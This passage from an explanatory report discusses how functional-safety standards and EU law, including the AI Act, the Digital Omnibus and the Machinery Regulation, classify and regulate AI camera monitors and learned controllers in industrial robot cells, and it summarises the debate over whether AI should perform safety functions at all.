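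The same camera and network can be at level C in one factory and A1 in another. If designers shrink the scanner's zone and rely on the camera to cover the area removed, the monitor moves from C to A1 even though its software hasn't changed. Evidence that was sufficient when the camera only supplemented the scanner is then far too weak.

A separate scale sorts AI by how well existing standards suit it. Class I is for AI that engineers can develop and review using those standards. A monitor that infers a casting's weight from motor load might qualify, because it relies on a known physical relationship that engineers can check, but an image network probably would not. For AI that does not fit, TR 5469 describes a three-stage method in which engineers select the properties the system needs at each stage and derive acceptance criteria from them. TR 5469 also covers switching to another controller,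 supervising AI with fixed limits, and using diverse redundant channels.

### Which standards are finished

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and contains no mandatory requirements, according to the testing and certification company Nemko. ISO and IEC are working on a technical specification, TS 22440, that would add requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, its first part covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used as a development tool. Engineers are meant to use the specification with existing functional safety standards, so it would not replace ISO 13849 or IEC 61508.

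ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* is progressing slowly. Part 1 became a registered project in May 2024, and DIN still listed it as a project in May 2026. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. That draft can still change, so a manufacturer that designs a monitor around it may have to revise the design.

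In 2025, ISO published the new edition of ISO 10218, which covers the robot itself and includes the rules on separation distance described earlier. ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively, was still being drafted in 2025. Until it is finished, makers of walking humanoids have no dedicated standard that defines a safe stop for a robot that can fall over.

### When EU law treats a monitor as high-risk

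The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, reserves its strictest duties for *high-risk* systems. AI in a machine is high-risk if it is either a safety component or itself a regulated product, and if EU product law also requires an outside body to assess the product's conformity.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of a safety component and has been in force since 27 July 2026. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property. The amendment adds that a component fulfils a safety function if its "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety" of people or property. AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as convenience, performance or quality control, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

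The definition of a safety component does not mention whether the manufacturer counts the component in its safety calculations. A camera monitor intended to prevent injuries therefore qualifies even if the engineers left it out of every calculation.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, support this reading. One of their examples is a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop or a speed reduction to prevent injury. They also cover AI that supervises another system's safety function, so a network that only checked whether the scanner was working would qualify.

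Under the draft, false negatives and false positives count as malfunctions, along with drift, late responses and loss of function. If the network in the earlier example misses a worker because it mistakes a grey sleeve for part of the rack, that is a malfunction even if every component works as specified, whereas there would be no fault under ISO 13849. The malfunction must be more than a theoretical possibility, and it must endanger someone or something in the particular product.

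The two tests give the following results for other AI in and around the example cell. These are interpretations, since the Commission discusses only the camera.

| AI system | Intended to prevent injury? | Could a malfunction endanger someone? | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera monitor that stops the arm for people | Yes | Yes, if people rely on it | Yes |
| Monitor that detects failed picks to reduce scrap | No | Only if its response is dangerous, such as a stop that swings the load | Depends on the response |
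| Learned policy | No | Yes, wherever the scanner and the arm's limits do not prevent contact | Probably |
| Network that inspects finished parts for scratches | No | No | No |

The draft's example of lane assistance closely parallels the learned policy. A car maker may sell lane assistance as a convenience, but it can still be a safety component because a malfunction could steer the car into a collision. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the definition just by calling a monitor a productivity tool.

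### Who has to assess the monitor

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, determines whether an outside body has to assess the monitor. It takes effect on 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks.

Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists products that always need an outside assessment. They include safety components that ensure a safety function and whose behaviour wholly or partly evolves through machine learning. A monitor that keeps learning in the factory clearly belongs on this list. The case is less clear for a network that its developers freeze before delivery, because its behaviour evolved only during training.

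Freezing the network probably makes less difference than it seems, because Part B lists protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these devices internally only if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is one that the EU has formally recognised, so following it creates a presumption of compliance. EUROGIP reports that the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards for AI yet, so manufacturers may find it hard to assess a learned detector internally.

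Under the European Commission's draft, safety components in either part of Annex I are high-risk, even if internal assessment is an option. A camera monitor for people would then be high-risk whether or not it continues to learn.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Until July 2026, machinery was in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, where all the duties for high-risk AI apply directly. The Omnibus moved it to Section B, where only a few provisions of the Act apply, including the rule for classifying systems as high-risk. The monitor can therefore still be high-risk under the AI Act, but most of the manufacturer's duties will come from the Machinery Regulation.

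The Commission must write those duties into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. Either institution can block such an act by objecting within two months, a period they can extend by another two (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). The acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. They must also cover quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

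For the example cell, the manufacturer would probably have to show that its training data include people in awkward postures, keep records of the monitor's alarms, and collect factories' reports of missed workers. The exact duties depend on how the Commission drafts the acts.

Until harmonised standards or common specifications for high-risk AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can follow those adopted under the AI Act. A monitor that complies with them is presumed to meet the machinery requirements for high-risk AI.

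The draft guidelines do not yet reflect these changes. They quote the old definition of a safety component and an outdated list of the provisions that apply in Section B. Their main test should still hold, because the Omnibus now defines a safety function in almost the same words. However, the draft includes AI whose malfunction "could" endanger people, while a new paragraph of the AI Act refers to AI whose malfunction "would" do so, and this difference could matter in borderline cases.

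According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission extended its consultation on the guidelines to 23 July 2026 and plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), dated 12 November 2026, still calls them a draft. The final version will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach.

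### Whether AI should have any safety duty

EU law allows AI safety components but regulates them. Some safety specialists, including Michael Bearman in *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026), would keep AI out of this role altogether.

Caution is justified because engineers can test only a sample of a network's behaviour, and manufacturers that rely on the network for safety may weaken other protections. Excluding AI from safety functions prevents that reliance, at least formally.

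But a complete ban would also exclude monitors that can only add stops. In the example cell, a monitor with 80% coverage would protect the worker leaning over the rack in four cases out of five. Removing it because it misses the fifth would leave the worker with no protection from either device. ISO/IEC think AI may offer new ways to reduce risk, and expect increasingly complex and automated systems to need advanced safety concepts to keep risk acceptable.

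For a fenced or scanner-guarded arm, the two positions differ less than they seem to, because the manufacturer can make the cell acceptable with conventional devices and add the monitor without claiming safety credit for it. The disagreement matters more for a humanoid working among people, because a scanner that stopped the robot whenever anyone was near would make it almost useless. If such a robot has to distinguish a passer-by from someone about to touch its arm, it may need learned perception for its primary protection. The published evidence does not yet support crediting a learned detector with that protection.

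### Whether the machinery change weakens protection

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argues in Social Europe that moving machinery out of Section A was an avoidable risk. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, leaving no record of what went wrong. It objects that manufacturers will have no equivalent AI-specific rules until the delegated acts apply, and that nobody knows how fully those acts will reproduce the old duties. Standards can only partly fill the gap, it says, because they explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

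Supporters of the change wanted to stop two laws from regulating the same machine. Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that the industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the exemption and that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had called for industrial AI to be freed from a regulatory "straightjacket". But the consumer organisation BEUC said the reform as a whole created dangerous loopholes. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, so that a manufacturer does not have to assess the AI component under one law and the complete machine under another. It adds that the result depends on what the delegated acts contain.

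The ETUC replies that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work. The Commission's draft guidelines support this, since they describe how manufacturers could include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management. This weakens the case for the move, although one set of rules is still simpler to follow than two.

The Machinery Regulation has some AI-specific duties, though none as detailed as the AI Act's rules on training data. For autonomous control systems with self-evolving behaviour, it requires manufacturers to enable the recording of safety-related decisions and retain the data for a year. These records would help investigate an accident like the one in the forklift example, if the forklift's AI counts as self-evolving. The ETUC's claim that the regulation has no equivalent AI-specific duties is therefore too strong if it means that the regulation doesn't address AI.

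The ETUC also fears that a narrower definition of a safety component could exclude the forklift's braking system. The amended definition does not seem to exclude it. The system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent collisions, and the Act would also include it if its failure endangered people. The concern applies more to any future narrowing of the definition.

Most of the gap before August 2028 would exist even if machinery had not moved to Section B. Under the original AI Act, the duties for AI in products would have applied from August 2027, but the Omnibus postponed them by a year, even for products that stayed in Section A, such as lifts and toys. If the Commission's delegated acts are complete and on time, makers of robot monitors will face equivalent duties on the same date as makers of AI for lifts.

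The move matters more if the delegated acts are late or incomplete. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates for high-risk AI apply whether or not standards are ready. For a lift, the AI Act's duties therefore begin on 2 August 2028 even if the standards are unfinished. For a robot cell, the detailed duties begin only once the Commission adopts a delegated act and neither Parliament nor the Council blocks it. If that process fails, the general machinery requirements still apply, but the AI Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems do not automatically take effect.
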